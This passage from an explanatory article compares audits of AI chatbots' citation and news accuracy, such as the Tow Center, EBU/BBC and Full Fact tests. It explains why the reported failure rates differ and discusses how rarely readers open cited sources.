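The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a narrower skill, identifying the source of an excerpt. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight chatbots with search an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Pasting the same excerpts into Google returned the original article among the first three results.

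The chatbots gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 links, 154 led to error pages. Some chatbots cited copies on other sites, so the original publisher got no credit or traffic.

These results are much worse than those in HalluHard, where search cut reference failures on research questions to 6–7%, but the tests differed. A model that writes its own answer can cite any suitable page it finds, while Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar accepted only one article for each excerpt. They also tested older models, and some publishers had blocked the chatbots' software from reading their sites.

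The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) ran a broader test for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions, in 14 languages, from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked each answer's accuracy and sourcing, and whether it separated fact from opinion and gave enough context.

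They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Some answers still named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. Gemini's overall rate was 76% and the other three products' rates were between 30% and 37%, so the 45% figure isn't typical of any of them. Most of the difference came from sourcing, with significant problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and fewer than 25% of each other product's.

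The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. The share of answers it judged to have a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, so the products seem to have improved.

Asking each question once can hide how much a chatbot's answers vary. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on six days out of seven, a single test will usually mark it correct. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, therefore asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers factual questions as well as disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

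Full Fact found that the models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main misinformation about the sensitive subjects. However, the models sometimes presented an outdated policy or figure as current, were inconsistent about attributing claims to sources, and in a handful of cases gave inconsistent answers. Several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Even if such an answer cited an official page about England that supported it word for word, it would still mislead a reader in Scotland.

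Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. Checking claims one at a time can miss this kind of failure, because every sentence in such an answer could have a sound citation.

### Why the rates differ so much

The published failure rates for systems with search range from 17% to over 60%, but they measure different things.

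| Test | Unit | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues, three legal tools | Answer | False, or cites a source that doesn't support it | 17–33% |
| Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Claim, except in programming | Source missing or doesn't support the claim | 30% |
| SourceCheckup, GPT-4o | Statement | The cited sources don't support it | About 30% |
| SourceCheckup, GPT-4o | Answer | At least one unsupported statement | Nearly 50% |
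| European Broadcasting Union and BBC, four assistants | Answer | At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Tow Center, eight chatbots | Answer | Wrong details for a given article | Over 60% |

How well cited answers score depends heavily on whether a test counts sentences or citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the answers of four early generative search engines. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, while 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The figures differ partly because a sentence with no citation lowers the first but not the second.

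Error rates are usually higher when counted by answer than by statement, because one unsupported statement makes the whole answer count as faulty. If an answer had five statements and each independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, 83% of answers would contain at least one unsupported statement. In SourceCheckup, only about half of GPT-4o's answers did, even though a typical answer was probably at least that long, so the unsupported statements must have clustered in certain answers. If the answers were equally long, around 60% of the statements in the faulty ones lacked support. A reader who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

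Counting refusals in the total can also make an error rate look low. In the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot declined 104 of its 200 queries and got 66 of the other 96 completely wrong, which is 33% of all queries but 69% of those it answered. Ask Practical Law AI's 17% looks low for the same reason.

The tests also differ in difficulty. SourceCheckup uses ordinary medical questions, while Fan and colleagues wrote HalluHard to be challenging. GPT-4o failed on about 30% of claims in SourceCheckup, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about the same share in HalluHard. That doesn't mean they are equally reliable, because Opus faced harder questions and HalluHard's judge could follow citations into the full text of papers. The legal results also don't show that the specialised tools of 2024 were as good as the general models of 2026, which failed on 33–36% of legal claims in HalluHard. The rate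 for the specialised tools is per answer, so it can't be compared directly with HalluHard's rate per claim.

Judges also disagree about how much support is enough. Disrupts' article, drafted by an AI assistant and approved by an editor, has the headline that chatbots "fail civic fact tests", but Full Fact itself called the overall picture "mixed". A lenient judge would accept the headline because the chatbots failed some questions, while a strict one would mark it as unsupported. Automatic judges score thousands of such cases, so a small change in their instructions could move a result by several points.

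The results may also depend on who marks the answers. Journalists are good at spotting distortions of their own stories because they know them well. But their employers are in dispute with AI companies over the use of those stories, and a news organisation may count a missing link as a significant problem when another reader would not.

Comparisons within one test are the safest guide for choosing a product, because each product gets the same questions and is judged by the same standard. This applies to Gemini's sourcing problems in the broadcasters' test and to the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. Even these rankings can quickly become outdated as companies update their products.

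### Whether readers open the sources

Someone opened the sources in all these tests, but readers often don't open them. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to a comment article in the trade publication *Press Gazette* (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

Records of what people do suggest even less checking. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside the AI summary on 1% of their visits to results pages that had one. This is consistent with the self-reported figure, since people who only occasionally open a source can truthfully say they click through. Google searches are also often quick questions that don't call for checking.

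Many people see such text. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 20% of respondents across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. Participants asked the chatbot questions and saw answers with no citations, one or five. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

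*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) suggests that trust in an AI answer also depends on which news outlet it cites. That is reasonable if the outlet reported the claim. When the citation is a content failure, the answer gains credibility from an outlet that never published the claim. Publishers have an interest in this finding because it strengthens their case for payment.

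Even a well-written answer needs its citations checked. Liu, Zhang and Liang found that people tended to rate answers with better citation support as less fluent and less useful. They noticed that these answers often copied or closely paraphrased web pages, including parts that didn't answer the question.

Given these results, citations could do harm when readers don't check them. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 100 readers would believe a certain false statement without a citation and 60 would believe it with one, but anyone who opens the source rejects the statement. If a quarter of readers open the source, 45 believe the statement, fewer than without the citation. If only 1% open it, about 59 believe the statement. With these numbers, the citation reduces false belief only if more than one reader in six opens the source.

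The calculation leaves out the fact that citations also make true statements more believable. It also assumes that each reader must find the error alone, when one person who checks can warn everyone else. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers exposed the invented decisions by searching for them and finding nothing, which they could not have done if the brief had made the same legal argument without naming any cases.

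Readers can often catch bad citations without opening every link. If three of an answer's ten claims have bad citations, a reader who checks the citations for three claims at random has a 71% chance of finding at least one bad one. An unsupported claim without a citation takes more work to check, because the reader has to search for evidence, and finding none doesn't prove the claim false.

A wrong answer that readers can check is better than one they can't, as long as checking is easy. Readers can easily check a claim against an exact quotation like GopherCite's, but not against a linked 60-page medical guideline.
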